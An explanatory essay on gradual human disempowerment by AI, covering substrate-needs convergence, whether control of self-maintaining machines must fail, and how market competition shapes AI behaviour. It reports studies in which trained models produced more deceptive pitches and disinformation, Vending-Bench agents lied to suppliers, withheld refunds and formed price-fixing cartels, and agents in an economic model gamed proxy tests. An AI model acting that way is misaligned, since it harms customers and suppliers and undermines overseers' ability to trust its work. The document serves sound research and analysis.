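Davidson himself suggested that the advice could also fail if companies find that customers prefer AI that flatters them, and gradually stop selling AI that tells them unpleasant things. He thought this unlikely to go very far, because AI has to be accurate where users can check it, and that accuracy may carry over to subjects where they can't.

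Some evidence suggests that people like being misled. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs or values, or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, and were more common when people discussed relationships or how to live. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm. The study could not follow users afterwards, so it measured the risk of disempowerment rather than how much power anyone lost.

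*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a system that can only give advice. As its user comes to trust it and stops checking the answers, the system in effect starts making the decisions. A company may correctly find before release that no single answer can do much harm, but that finding can become outdated as the user's trust grows.

### Resistance

Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that Kulveit and colleagues underestimate how strongly people would fight back. He writes that in their account nearly all the feedback makes things worse, and society slides towards disaster with little organised opposition. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly for limits on AI. The workers AI threatens today are often highly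 skilled, which may help them organise.

He also expects countries to differ. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese government has tighter control over companies, so the same technology could have different effects in each. Kulveit and colleagues describe a global and permanent loss, which would require all these countries to reach the same outcome despite their differences.

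The machine-breakers had little lasting effect on automation, as Jedlička acknowledges. The screenwriters had more leverage because studios needed scripts. This suggests that organised resistance works best early, while employers still depend on the people resisting. Competition between countries could also weaken resistance, if countries that protect workers fall behind and then relax their rules. But Jedlička's criticism is still a reason to think a smooth decline is less likely. People might win lasting protections, or violent conflict might break out long before machines could run the economy.

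### Measuring the change

Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how likely any of this is. Mowshowitz considers it the default outcome if engineers solve alignment, while Davidson considers it much less likely than other disasters. There is too little evidence to settle their disagreement. Davidson also thinks society can leave much of the work until the problem appears, because a gradual change gives people time to study it and AI could help them respond. That plan only works if people recognise the change while they can still reverse it.

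Disempowerment would be difficult to recognise, because people can rely on AI without losing control of their lives, just as patients can rely on doctors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rates human influence on a scale from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence), and counts disempowerment as permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain what they lost. It treats the scale as shorthand, because somebody has to decide which kinds of influence matter and whose influence counts.

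*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds that even for military AI, human control still needs a formal definition. Once researchers have one, they could follow the same institutions for years to see whether human control declines. A defence ministry, for instance, might record how often officers overrule an AI system's recommendations. If they did so less often, they might have stopped using their own judgement, or the recommendations might have improved, so someone would also need to check the decisions.

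### Remedies without a plan

Kulveit and colleagues want governments to measure human influence, limit AI's influence and strengthen people's. They suggest higher taxes on larger AI revenues, with the money going to people, and rules that require human oversight of important decisions. Governments could also restrict what AI systems may own. To help people keep up, they propose faster and more representative forms of democracy, and AI delegates that argue for each person's interests.

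They admit that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. Mowshowitz explains why several of the proposals might fail. An AI system barred from owning property could pay a person to own it on its behalf. A human reviewer is unlikely to overrule a decision they can't follow when they will lose their job for causing delays. Cultural norms against relying on AI would have to survive while people who broke them grew richer.

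The tax would itself make governments depend on AI revenue, which is what worries Kulveit and colleagues. It might also raise less than people hope. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) tests a package of robot taxes, digital services taxes and more domestic data centres for a British state after automation. The package raises about 5.2% of output and restores a public investment fund to more than three times output. Income tax and national insurance now raise roughly three times as much, so the package could not replace them unless the fund's returns made up much of the difference.

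Davidson suggested a way to make people less dependent on the government's goodwill for each year's income. The state would tax AI once to give everyone some capital, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. A person with 200,000 invested at a 5% return would receive 10,000 a year without having to campaign for it. The government would still have to protect the investment, and the income would pay for less land if rents grew faster than the investment did.

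Agreements between countries could protect such schemes from competition, and AI may eventually make agreements easier to enforce. Duvenaud fears that this will happen too late. People have a great deal of influence now but are bad at coordinating, and by the time coordination becomes easy, machines may be doing it instead of people.

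## The argument that machines and organic life need different environments

In Korinek's model, people lose land because machines can pay more for it. The philosopher Forrest Landry thinks machines could make the earth uninhabitable without outbidding anyone, even if engineers had given them good intentions. Machines consist largely of metal and silicon, and making them takes temperatures and chemicals that would kill almost any plant or animal. Landry argues that machines able to maintain themselves would gradually change their surroundings to suit their own parts.

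Remmelt Ellen, whom Landry mentors, calls this "substrate-needs convergence". A substrate is the material that something consists of, and "convergence" refers to the claim that machines would end up serving the needs of that material whatever goals they started with. Ellen (2023), in *The Control Problem*, presented the argument to AI safety researchers and credited Landry with the reasoning. Petillo (2024), in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, set it out in nine steps, which come down to five claims:

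1. Machinery that maintains itself has to keep making new parts, and the parts and their software vary.
2. Variants that help their own kind of part to last or multiply become more common.
3. No control system can stop enough of these variants to keep the machinery to its original goals.
4. Machine parts need different conditions from organic life.
5. Machines can take resources from living things more easily than living things can take them back.

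Petillo tried only to show that the argument is plausible and took no position on whether it is correct. Landry, however, considers it guaranteed that general AI will not be aligned with human interests, and calls general AI "the final ecological hazard", according to The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181* (2023).

### Parts that wear out and vary

The argument applies only to machinery that could keep running without people. It would have to include mines, refineries, chip factories and power stations as well as computers, and be able to repair them all. Alexander's loop of steel and robot companies would qualify if it made everything it used. In *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’*, Ellen (2025) did not expect such machinery within the next few years, because making machines work on their own takes a lot of trial and error.

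Every physical part eventually wears out, so the machinery has to produce replacements. No two parts are exactly alike, and software that learns keeps changing. Suppose damp air corrodes the equipment in an automated factory, and one version of the control software happens to dry out the surrounding land. The factory runs longer and makes more equipment, which carries the same software. After many rounds there are more such factories and less damp land, although no person or machine set out to dry it.

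Ellen argues that anyone who denies that this kind of selection would happen must assume that none of the quadrillions of variants ever has the slightest advantage. This is a good argument that some selection would happen, but it does not show how strong the selection would be or that the successful variants would be the ones that harm living things. For example, a pump with a better seal could last longer without damaging a forest.

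### What chips need and what bodies need

Chip manufacture is Ellen's main example of the difference in needs. Factories make chips from silicon, which comes from quartz and melts at about 1,400 °C. They slice the purified silicon into wafers and cut circuits into them with acids and gases, several of which are poisonous. The finished chip works most efficiently in the cold. A human body needs to stay near 37 °C. It would burn at the temperature of molten silicon, and well below 0 °C the water in its cells would freeze and burst them.

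*On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, Roman Yen's summary of Landry's work, makes the comparison more general. Carbon compounds, on which life depends, mostly react between −100 and 500 °C, while silicon compounds mostly react between 500 and 3,000 °C. People need oxygen and water, both of which corrode many metals. Living things also recycle one another's atoms, but they do not feed on worn-out computers, so material that goes into machines does not return to the food chain by itself.

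These differences are real, but today's chip factories show that the two environments can exist side by side. The heat and poisons stay inside sealed equipment, and people work a few metres away at room temperature. Furnace operators also want to keep the heat in because losing it wastes energy. Ellen accepts that machines can control temperature and pressure locally but calls this point misleading, because the machines would also depend on innumerable other conditions that their control systems could not track. This claim is hard to test without a list of those conditions.

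A reader of Ellen's essay offered a precedent from biology. More than two billion years ago, microbes began releasing oxygen as a waste product, and the gas is thought to have poisoned much of the life that had evolved without it. The change to the atmosphere was unplanned. But it took many millions of years, and organisms that cannot tolerate oxygen still live in mud and in the human gut.

Asked about computers made from carbon, the element living things are built on, Yen answers that they would still compete with people for materials, much as people have taken resources from chimpanzees, whose bodies work almost exactly like ours. This answer makes the argument less dependent on furnaces and acids, but also much closer to Korinek's, in which the danger comes from machines and people needing the same scarce resources.

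Petillo points out that people depend on the forests and rivers they damage, so each local collapse gives them a reason to stop. Self-sufficient machines that need a different environment would have no such reason, like the robot-run companies in Critch's story.

### How markets would lead to self-sufficient machines

A machine economy can develop without anyone wanting one. As with Alexander's battery company, each step in replacing people can pay for itself, including the step where machines take over repairing and building other machines. Ellen notes that self-reproducing machines are expensive to start, and that people are covering this cost by racing to build the factories and power supplies. Landry told The Jim Rutt Show that market incentives and the belief that general AI would solve almost any problem would push companies to keep extending systems built for narrow tasks.

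The human economy depends on food, water and air, because people need these before they can do anything else. An economy of machines would depend on electricity, spare parts and raw materials. Companies that supplied these would grow, while farms would lose customers as people lost their wages. Once the machines could maintain themselves, selection among their parts would continue even if the selection among firms that Pueyo described ended.

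Living things would then need a barrier between their environment and that of the machines. Yen argues that only machines could build one strong enough, and that people would have nothing to offer them in return. Landry divides all work into physical labour, intellectual labour and reproduction. Machines would be stronger and faster at the first two, and human reproduction cannot produce machine parts. The barrier would also have to last forever without any holes, because machines that got through would multiply on the other side.

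The claim about payment is too strong. Because of comparative advantage, machines could still gain from human work, though perhaps not enough to keep the workers alive, and Ellen concedes that brains process information using far less energy than current chips. The demand for a perfect barrier also assumes that nothing, including the machines maintaining the barrier, could remove the first machines to get through.

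Companies may also never find it worthwhile to replace everyone with machines, according to an argument by Igor Krawczuk that Ellen reports. The supply chains behind fully automated industry would be very expensive to run, and a company cannot dismiss its machines in a recession to save money. People also heal themselves, find their own food and cope with surprises. Krawczuk therefore expects companies to keep them, while using software to watch them, direct them and weaken their bargaining power. That would be bad for workers, but the machines would still depend on them, so the process Landry describes could not begin.

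### Can machines correct their own errors?

The argument depends most on its third claim, that control must eventually fail. If a control system can keep harmful variants rare, the rest of the argument does not matter much. Several readers of Petillo's summary named this claim as the main point of disagreement, and Petillo agreed that the conclusion depends on it.

One objection is that computers already copy software perfectly billions of times a day. They check each copy against the original and repair any difference, so a designer could store an AI system's goals in many places and restore any copy that changed. Ellen agrees that this works for a single wrong digit. It works less well for a system that keeps learning, because the new software has no original to compare it with. Whether an output is an error can also depend on its context. A filter that blocks the word "kill" would also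 block discussion of killing a bill in parliament.

Other readers suggested separating the system's knowledge from its goals, so that the knowledge could grow while the goals stayed fixed. Ellen replies that whatever protects the goals must keep learning in order to recognise new threats, and so needs protection too. This is a serious difficulty if the protector has to be as flexible as the system it protects, but nobody has shown that it does.

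Imperfect correction can be enough. Suppose a harmful variant becomes 1% more common each time the machinery replaces its parts. If inspections remove 2% of the copies in each round of replacement, the variant shrinks by about 1% a round and eventually dies out. If they remove none, it doubles in about 70 rounds.

Ellen's best answer is that inspections remove the variants they recognise, which leaves room for those they cannot detect. In Ely and Szentes's model, for example, a slight enough bias towards self-copying escapes the market's penalty. But a control system could detect the damage without identifying the variant that caused it. A machine with the goal of keeping people alive could measure the oxygen in the air and the poisons in the water, and change its behaviour when either reading got worse.

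This approach can miss harms that nobody has thought to measure. Companies began using chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators around 1930, but chemists did not work out until 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut their use, and the ozone layer is now recovering. The episode supports Ellen's claim that side effects can go unnoticed for decades, but it counts against the claim that they must build up until it is too late. Petillo's point about dependence also applies here, because the people who banned the gases needed the ozone layer themselves.

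The replies to Petillo's readers include a similar example from aviation. Boeing and its regulator had every reason to be careful after two 737 Max crashes, but a panel still blew off another 737 Max in flight in January 2024. This shows that small mistakes can get past several layers of checks. Regulators then grounded similar planes until engineers had inspected them, so the mistake did not spread.

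Landry also relies on mathematics. He told The Jim Rutt Show that Rice's theorem makes it impossible to predict whether an AI system will be safe. The theorem says that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a given way. Engineers can still prove that a particular program is safe and refuse to run those they cannot check. Yen replies that an AI system free to rewrite itself would not keep to programs that anyone could check. As a commenter on the summary pointed out, there is no strong reason why people have to build such a system.

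No published proof shows that control must fail. Petillo considered a proof beyond the scope of the summary, and when a reader asked where to find one, a proponent answered that people would first have to spend time understanding the argument. That may be true of an unfamiliar idea, but the claim remains a conjecture until a proof appears.

### A single system

Ellen argues that even a single coordinated system would be subject to selection, because it would still be a population of varied parts. Its robots and computers would store different software, wear out at different rates and contribute differently to the next generation of equipment.

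Petillo compares this with cancer. The immune system destroys most cells that start multiplying out of control, but some resist it and kill the body. The comparison also supports the opposing view, because a body keeps trillions of cells working together for decades. Animals evolved their defences because animals with weak defences died and others replaced them. A single worldwide system would have no rival to replace it if its defences failed, although it could examine and redesign its own parts in ways that no animal can.

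A cancer harms the body it grows in, but a variant that harmed people would not necessarily harm the machinery. Ellen compares such variants to healthy gut bacteria, and compares human-imposed safeguards to an immune system that attacks those bacteria by mistake. He expects selection to remove the safeguards because machinery without them would grow faster. This argument is more convincing for many competing systems than for one, since a system without competitors loses very little by growing slowly.

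### Would a machine that cared about people stop this?

A commenter on Yen's summary objected that the argument only restates the usual alignment problem. The commenter reasoned that if engineers fail to make an AI system care about people, it will have no reason to protect them, but if the engineers succeed, it will not need to be paid to do so. Landry replied that two beings can stay aligned only as far as they share a metabolism, the process by which they take energy from their surroundings. The chimpanzee example suggests that a shared metabolism is not enough, since people and chimpanzees have nearly the same one.

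The summary also fails to show that a machine that cared about people would be unable to save them. When asked why a machine could not simply keep temperature and a few other conditions within a safe range, Yen answers that it would have no reason to, because people could not pay it. This explains only why an indifferent machine would let people die, which few AI safety researchers dispute.

Another reader thought that if people could work out the danger, a well-aligned superintelligence would too, and would shut down before it did any harm. One reply to Petillo's summary was that such a system might conclude that protecting people was impossible and pursue some other goal. That reply depends on the system already caring about something more than it cared about people.

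One reader, who considered Landry's scenario plausible but not logically inevitable, suggested that machines might also leave the earth alone because they had the rest of the solar system to use, or might develop a mutually beneficial relationship with living things, as different organisms have done before. Ellen thinks it is unsound to assume that machinery built on the earth would stop using the earth's resources. Petillo adds that sceptics have to explain why any part of the natural world would stay off limits to machines forever. But Landry claims that the outcome is certain, so the burden of proof is at least partly his.

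### How long it would take

Ellen wrote in 2023 that the relevant timescale was "decades to centuries", and cited Landry's estimate that machines would destroy the ecosystem in less than 500 years. In the 2025 essay he wrote that human extinction would be "at most hundreds of years" away once self-sufficient machines existed, but admitted that he could not calculate the rate. One reader expected selection to be so weak, and superintelligent machines so good at correcting errors, that the effect might not be measurable before the sun dies.

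How fast this would happen depends mainly on how quickly variants can spread. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calculated in 2007 that a gene with a 3% advantage would take an average of 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. That is about 19,000 years for humans, with generations of 25 years. It would be about 3,800 years for machine parts that last five years, and just over two years for software that copied itself once a day. Ellen stresses that software can move between existing machines almost instantly and that learning produces better changes than random mutation. Fast copying would also help a control system, which could send out corrections just as quickly. Changing the atmosphere or the oceans would also take much longer than changing a program.

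Ellen's essay supports the estimate of a few centuries by extrapolating from energy use. It claims that technology's energy use has grown exponentially for about 1,000 years and that, if this continues, waste heat will make the earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in less than 400 years. By a rough calculation, reaching that temperature would take growth of about 3% a year. Energy use cannot have grown that fast for the past 1,000 years, because the whole world would have started with about three watts, less than the roughly 100 watts a single human body gives off. If energy use grew by 1% a year instead, the waste heat would warm the surface by less than 1 °C over the next 400 years.

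## Does market competition corrupt AI systems or restrain them?

Researchers can already study how selection changes AI systems that sell things, though nobody can yet experiment on self-sufficient machines. One test is to have an AI model write sales pitches, train it on the pitches that win customers, and check whether it has become less honest. Competition might also restrain AI, because a firm loses money when its software spends computing time on things the firm doesn't need.

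### Training AI models to win customers, votes and likes

El and Zou (2025) trained AI models to beat rivals in three simulated markets, and presented the work, *Moloch's Bargain*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. The title comes from an essay by Scott Alexander, who used Moloch, a god that demanded child sacrifice, as an image of competition that makes everyone give up what they value (Language Log, *Moloch's bargain*).

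The study used two small models that anyone can download and retrain, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote sales pitches from descriptions of electronic goods on Amazon, campaign speeches from the biographies of real candidates, and social media posts from news articles. Both models were always instructed to stay faithful to the source.

The model wrote two versions for each product, candidate or article, and a simulated audience of 20 chose between them. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played every audience member, using short descriptions of characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

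El and Zou compared two ways of training a model on audience reactions. In "rejection fine-tuning", they trained the model to reproduce the version of a pitch that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning it had written beforehand, and discarded the other version. In "text feedback", they also trained the model to predict what each audience member thought of the two versions, so it could learn which parts of a pitch appealed to people.

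A larger model, GPT-4o, then judged messages about new products, candidates and articles. It checked the sales pitches for deceptive business conduct and the speeches and posts for numbers missing from the source, which El and Zou counted as disinformation. It also looked for populist phrases such as "take back" and for posts that encouraged dangerous or illegal acts. In one pitch, a model trained with text feedback described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. One post raised the death toll of a bombing in Pakistan from 78 to 80.

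### What the percentages mean

El and Zou summarised their results in three pairs of figures:

- A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing.
- A 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric.
- A 7.5% increase in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

The gains are percentage points above an even split. A gain of 6.3% means that pitches from the trained Llama model beat pitches from the untrained one in 56.3% of contests, not that a shop would sell 6.3% more. The increases in harm are relative to starting rates that were mostly low. Deceptive marketing rose 14.0%, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or about three more in every thousand.

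The pairs for sales and elections also combine results from different training runs. The table lists each gain beside the harm from the same run.

| Task | Model and training | Contests won | Problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | Deceptive marketing | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | Deceptive marketing | 2.28% | 2.60% |
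| Elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| | | | Populist rhetoric | 26.69% | 30.01% |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| | | | Populist rhetoric | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| | | | Harmful encouragement | 1.60% | 1.86% |
| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

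Harm rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which won more likes with fewer invented numbers. Training made Qwen's sales pitches hardly any more successful, yet deceptive marketing in them rose from 0.91% to as much as 1.43%.

Small increases could still matter if companies retrain their models repeatedly. Suppose 2% of pitches contain an invented detail, and these pitches beat honest ones 60% of the time. About 2.4% of the winning pitches would then contain an invented detail. After ten rounds of training a model to match the winners, the share would reach about 11%, even though no one told the model to lie. El and Zou trained their models only once, so they did not test whether the increases compound.

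### How far to trust the results

The sales result is the weakest. GPT-4o judged the pitches three times, and Llama's 14.0% increase in deception comes from rates of 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54% before training and 2.73%, 2.54% and 2.54% after it. The whole increase is due to the one low rate before training and the one high rate after. The social media result for Qwen is much firmer, with rates between 1.56% and 1.76% before training and between 4.69% and 4.89% after it. One reader of Language Log mocked the "spurious precision" of figures such as 188.6%, and another doubted that the estimates justified a decimal place, criticisms that are right for at least the sales figure.

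El and Zou checked GPT-4o's judgements against human ones on 100 messages. The two mostly agreed, but GPT-4o missed four of the ten posts that people considered harmful encouragement. The study's definitions are also crude. A false claim without a number does not count as disinformation, but a correct number from another source does. El and Zou count populist language as misalignment because it oversimplifies issues and divides people, but it is not necessarily false, and a candidate who really is running against the establishment might want to use it.

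When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and place of residence, the models again learned to win. Deceptive marketing rose by 18.0% on average and populist rhetoric by 19.3%, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. Competition therefore seems to change models' output, but the kind of harm depends on the audience.

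Simulated buyers may not behave like real ones. When El and Zou showed 38 people pairs of product descriptions, the participants preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. This is good evidence that the model became more persuasive to people, but it does not show that the deceptive pitches were the persuasive ones. The participants also never received a product to compare with its description. El and Zou acknowledge that real customers might punish invented claims. They also point out that AI assistants may soon do much of the buying, which would make simulated customers a realistic test.

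Both models are small by the standards of 2026. A more capable model might more reliably follow the instruction to be truthful, or it might be better at finding falsehoods that sell.

### AI agents that run shops

Shop-running experiments test much more capable models on a whole business instead of a single message. In 2025 Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs put a version of Anthropic's Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. In *Project Vend*, the programmer Willison quotes the model's instructions, which told it to make a profit by stocking popular products and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, take notes, message customers and set prices. The shop lost money, partly because customers talked the model into discounts. Futurism describes a similar machine in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom that also lost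 money.

These shops soon improved. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) described seven real vending machines whose AI agents chose the products, prices and suppliers, while people restocked the shelves for a fee. Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, said in Fortune's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) that he no longer thought people could do much better than the agent in Anthropic's office. The company now also has AI-run stores and cafes. Petersson has an obvious interest in saying that his product works, but the agents are clearly much better than they were in the first shop.

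Andon Labs also runs a simulation, Vending-Bench, where agents can misbehave without hurting anyone. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent manages a vending machine for a simulated year, dealing with daily fees, disruptions and suppliers who may try to exploit it. TechFeed reports that each agent starts with $500 and is scored only on its final bank balance. In a competitive version called the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can trade with and message one another.

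Profits rose quickly in 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average in February, and by July Claude Opus 5 finished with $11,182. Both also lied to suppliers. Claude World reports that Opus 4.6 told one supplier it was a loyal customer that bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them. It had also bought from their competitors, but it got a 40% discount. It avoided paying refunds too, and listed this among its successful strategies at the end of the year. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes Opus 5 inventing competitors' quotes and paying customers only $8.54 in refunds across six runs of the Arena.

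Several models also fixed prices. Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its rivals to a cartel, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. It sent rivals to expensive suppliers and later denied it. Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could break the Sherman Act, the main American law against it, but later proposed that the sellers set minimum prices and divide up the products. It also broke 11 truces with its rivals, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke one. Breaking a truce is dishonest towards the other sellers, but customers gain when a price-fixing agreement collapses.

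Models did not always need to be dishonest to succeed. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that in April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 with honest tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused refunds. The report relies partly on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In the July Arena, GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

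Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported in May that Claude Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels than earlier versions and showed no deception that the company could find, but made less money. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards the earlier models, which had behaved deceptively and sought power. Andon Labs thinks models learn such behaviour when training rewards it, and then find ways to justify it to themselves. Comparing models cannot establish this, because each version differs from the last in many ways.

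The simulation probably makes cheating look more profitable than it is. Suppose a shop saves $3 by refusing a refund but loses a customer who would have brought in $1 of profit a month. After three months, the refusal has lost the shop money. Vending-Bench counts profits only until the end of the year, so it leaves out any later losses, and it has no courts that can fine an agent for cheating. An agent may also realise that its suppliers and customers are not real.

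Still, the results show why it is risky to rely on a general measure of a model's honesty. TechFeed notes that a few days before they came out, Anthropic had reported that Opus 5 behaved deceptively less often than its other recent models. Both findings can be correct, because a model may rarely deceive anyone in ordinary conversations but do it often when its only measure of success is money.

### How lost profit could restrain an AI agent

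In these simulations, the agents pursued the shop owner's goals and harmed suppliers and customers. An agent could also work against its owner. Pinter (2026) models this problem in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* and finds that markets partly correct it. Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks.

Each firm in the model owns some AI capacity, such as computing power, and leaves an AI agent to decide how to use it. The agent does useful work with part of the capacity and diverts the rest to an unauthorised task. A software agent, for instance, might spend its time passing performance tests without producing software that works. The owner knows what the agent values but cannot control how it uses the capacity. The agent tries to maximise:

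J = m × Π(a) + ψ × log(1 + b/b₀)

Here a is the capacity the agent uses for work and b is the capacity it diverts. Π is the firm's profit, and m is the fraction of it the agent expects the firm to keep. The other term is the "proxy score", the agent's reward for passing tests, which it weights by ψ. The constant b₀ determines how quickly further diversion becomes less rewarding. The agent diverts capacity until it would lose as much from lower profit by diverting one more unit as it would gain from a higher proxy score.

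Prices restrain AI agents because diversion makes useful work more valuable. Suppose agents throughout the economy divert half of their capacity from useful work. With the production figures from one of Pinter's examples, output falls by 13%. Firms need fewer workers, so wages also fall by 13%. Because useful AI work is scarcer and the workers employed alongside it are cheaper, one more unit of it adds 74% more to profit than before. This gives each agent a stronger reason to return to useful work.

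This discipline works partly by lowering wages, which hurts workers. It also works only if the agent cares about profit at all. Pinter suggests that it might, for example because the firm's revenue pays for the agent's computing power.

### When the discipline fails

Diversion can also harm other firms. Pinter mentions an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the model, the more capacity agents divert in total, the more likely a common loss becomes, meaning an event that destroys part of the whole economy's output:

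q = 1 − e^(−ξX)

X is total diversion, q is the probability of the loss, and ξ measures how dangerous diversion is. A common loss reduces profits but not the proxy score. For example, a coding agent can get credit for passing a test today even if the firm collapses next month. Agents that expect a loss therefore find useful work less attractive and divert more, which makes the loss more likely.

As a result, the same economy can settle into very different states. Pinter gives an example with three equilibria, in which agents divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity. If output without diversion is set at 100, the numbers in that example give roughly the following outcomes.

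| Capacity diverted | Output before any loss | Probability of a common loss | Expected income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99 | 14% | 86 |
| 35% | 92 | 83% | 17 |
| 87% | 66 | 99% | 2 |

The agents have the same goals in all three rows and differ only in what they expect other agents to do. The middle state is unstable because a small change in expectations moves the economy away from it. The example is deliberately extreme, because a common loss destroys 99% of income.

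The example also shows how suddenly the discipline can fail. If ψ is below about 0.017, agents divert nothing, so an agent can have the wrong goals and still behave well. As ψ rises to 0.027, diversion in the best equilibrium grows to around 15% of capacity. Just above 0.027, the only remaining equilibrium has agents diverting about 90%. A regulator who saw diversion rise gradually to 15% could easily conclude that there was plenty of time to act.

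This feedback disappears if a common loss reduces the agent's proxy score by the same proportion as it reduces profits. Developers might therefore weaken the feedback by tying an agent's reward to how its work turns out later, though a loss would still hurt everyone else.

To estimate realistic values, Pinter asked four AI models and collected twelve sets of answers. Their central estimates imply that agents would divert between 1% and 7% of capacity and that the yearly chance of a common loss would be between 0.1% and 1.3%, with no second, worse equilibrium. In some of the models' pessimistic scenarios, the chance of a loss is 68% and 83%. AI models are a questionable source for such estimates, and the low level of diversion comes mostly from their answers, so the exercise is weak evidence of how well markets restrain real agents.

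### What the model implies for policy

Firms in the basic model buy too much AI capacity. Each firm considers its own profits but ignores two other effects of its purchases. They raise wages, which makes useful AI work less profitable everywhere, and they add to the risk of a common loss. In one of Pinter's examples, firms install about 16% more capacity than is best for people.

A tax on AI capacity can backfire when there is more than one industry. Suppose makers of electronic devices install more AI and produce more devices. Software becomes scarce by comparison and its price rises, so agents at software firms have more reason to do useful work. In a numerical example, agents in one industry divert about 61% of their capacity and agents in the other divert 0.25%. A small tax on the first industry's capacity makes people better off, but a tax on the second makes them worse off. Taxing both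 at the same rate helps on balance. Pinter varied the agents' rewards in 27 ways, and a small common tax helped every time. A government would need detailed data to set different rates for different industries.

Firms can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that an agent cannot prepare for. If every firm verifies more, useful production expands and wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and cancels part of the improvement, so more verification on its own does not always make people better off. People are better off when firms shift a little money from buying AI capacity to checking it, because agents then divert less while the economy produces about as much as before.

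Who controls the agents also matters. If one AI provider directs the agents of many firms, it can anticipate that diversion will lower those firms' wage bills, which makes diversion more attractive, but also that it will expose all its clients to a common loss, which makes it less attractive. Either effect could be stronger, so a concentrated AI industry could be safer or more dangerous than a competitive one.

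The model's largest gap is that its agents' goals never change. El and Zou's training rewarded whatever won, which changed how their models behaved, and Ely and Szentes showed that selection could favour software with a slight bias towards copying itself. A market might restrain today's agents while gradually replacing them with ones that are harder to restrain.

### Are markets still efficient when AI makes the choices?

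According to the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics, a competitive market under certain conditions reaches a "Pareto efficient" outcome, meaning that nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off. To see why, suppose some people could gain without anyone losing. Those who gained would be getting things they could not afford, since otherwise they would already have bought them. Everyone else's share would cost at least as much as before, since otherwise they too could have bought something better. The new outcome would therefore cost more in total than everything the economy can produce, which is impossible.

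The theorem does not guarantee fairness. An economy in which one person owns nearly everything can be Pareto efficient, because helping the poor would mean taking something from that person.

Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, argues that the theorem quietly assumes that people make the choices and machines are tools. If AI systems also make choices, the proof still works under seven conditions:

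1. Society has decided in advance whose welfare counts.
2. Rights that matter to people's autonomy have a price, an owner or legal protection.
3. AI systems that choose for someone want what that person wants, or the price of using them corrects for the difference.
4. Nobody can manipulate another person's beliefs or wishes without paying for it or answering to a rule.
5. Buyers can verify what they are buying, where it came from and who is liable for it.
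6. No buyer or seller is powerful enough to influence prices, and everyone whose welfare counts makes the best choice they can afford.
7. There is always some small addition to what people have that would make them better off.

The experiments violate several of these conditions. A sales pitch with an invented material violates the one on verification, and a cartel of vending machines violates the one on prices. Companies could also use El and Zou's training to manipulate what people want, which over time could contribute to the cultural drift that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

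One of Perrier's examples is an AI shopping assistant that has learned an imperfect version of its owner's tastes. The owner can end up with the wrong goods even when all goods sell at prices that balance supply and demand. Perrier shows that the damage has a limit. If the assistant's valuation of every affordable purchase is within 5 points of the owner's, its choice can leave the owner at most 10 points worse off than the best alternative, because it might overrate what it buys by 5 and underrate that alternative by 5. This limit is reassuring only if someone can measure the gap between the two valuations.

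Forged certificates are another example. If AI can forge proof of quality so well that buyers cannot tell genuine goods from fakes, both sell at the same price, and sellers of genuine goods earn nothing extra for their quality. Liability rules and better verification could repair the market, but both take work that becomes more expensive relative to forgery.

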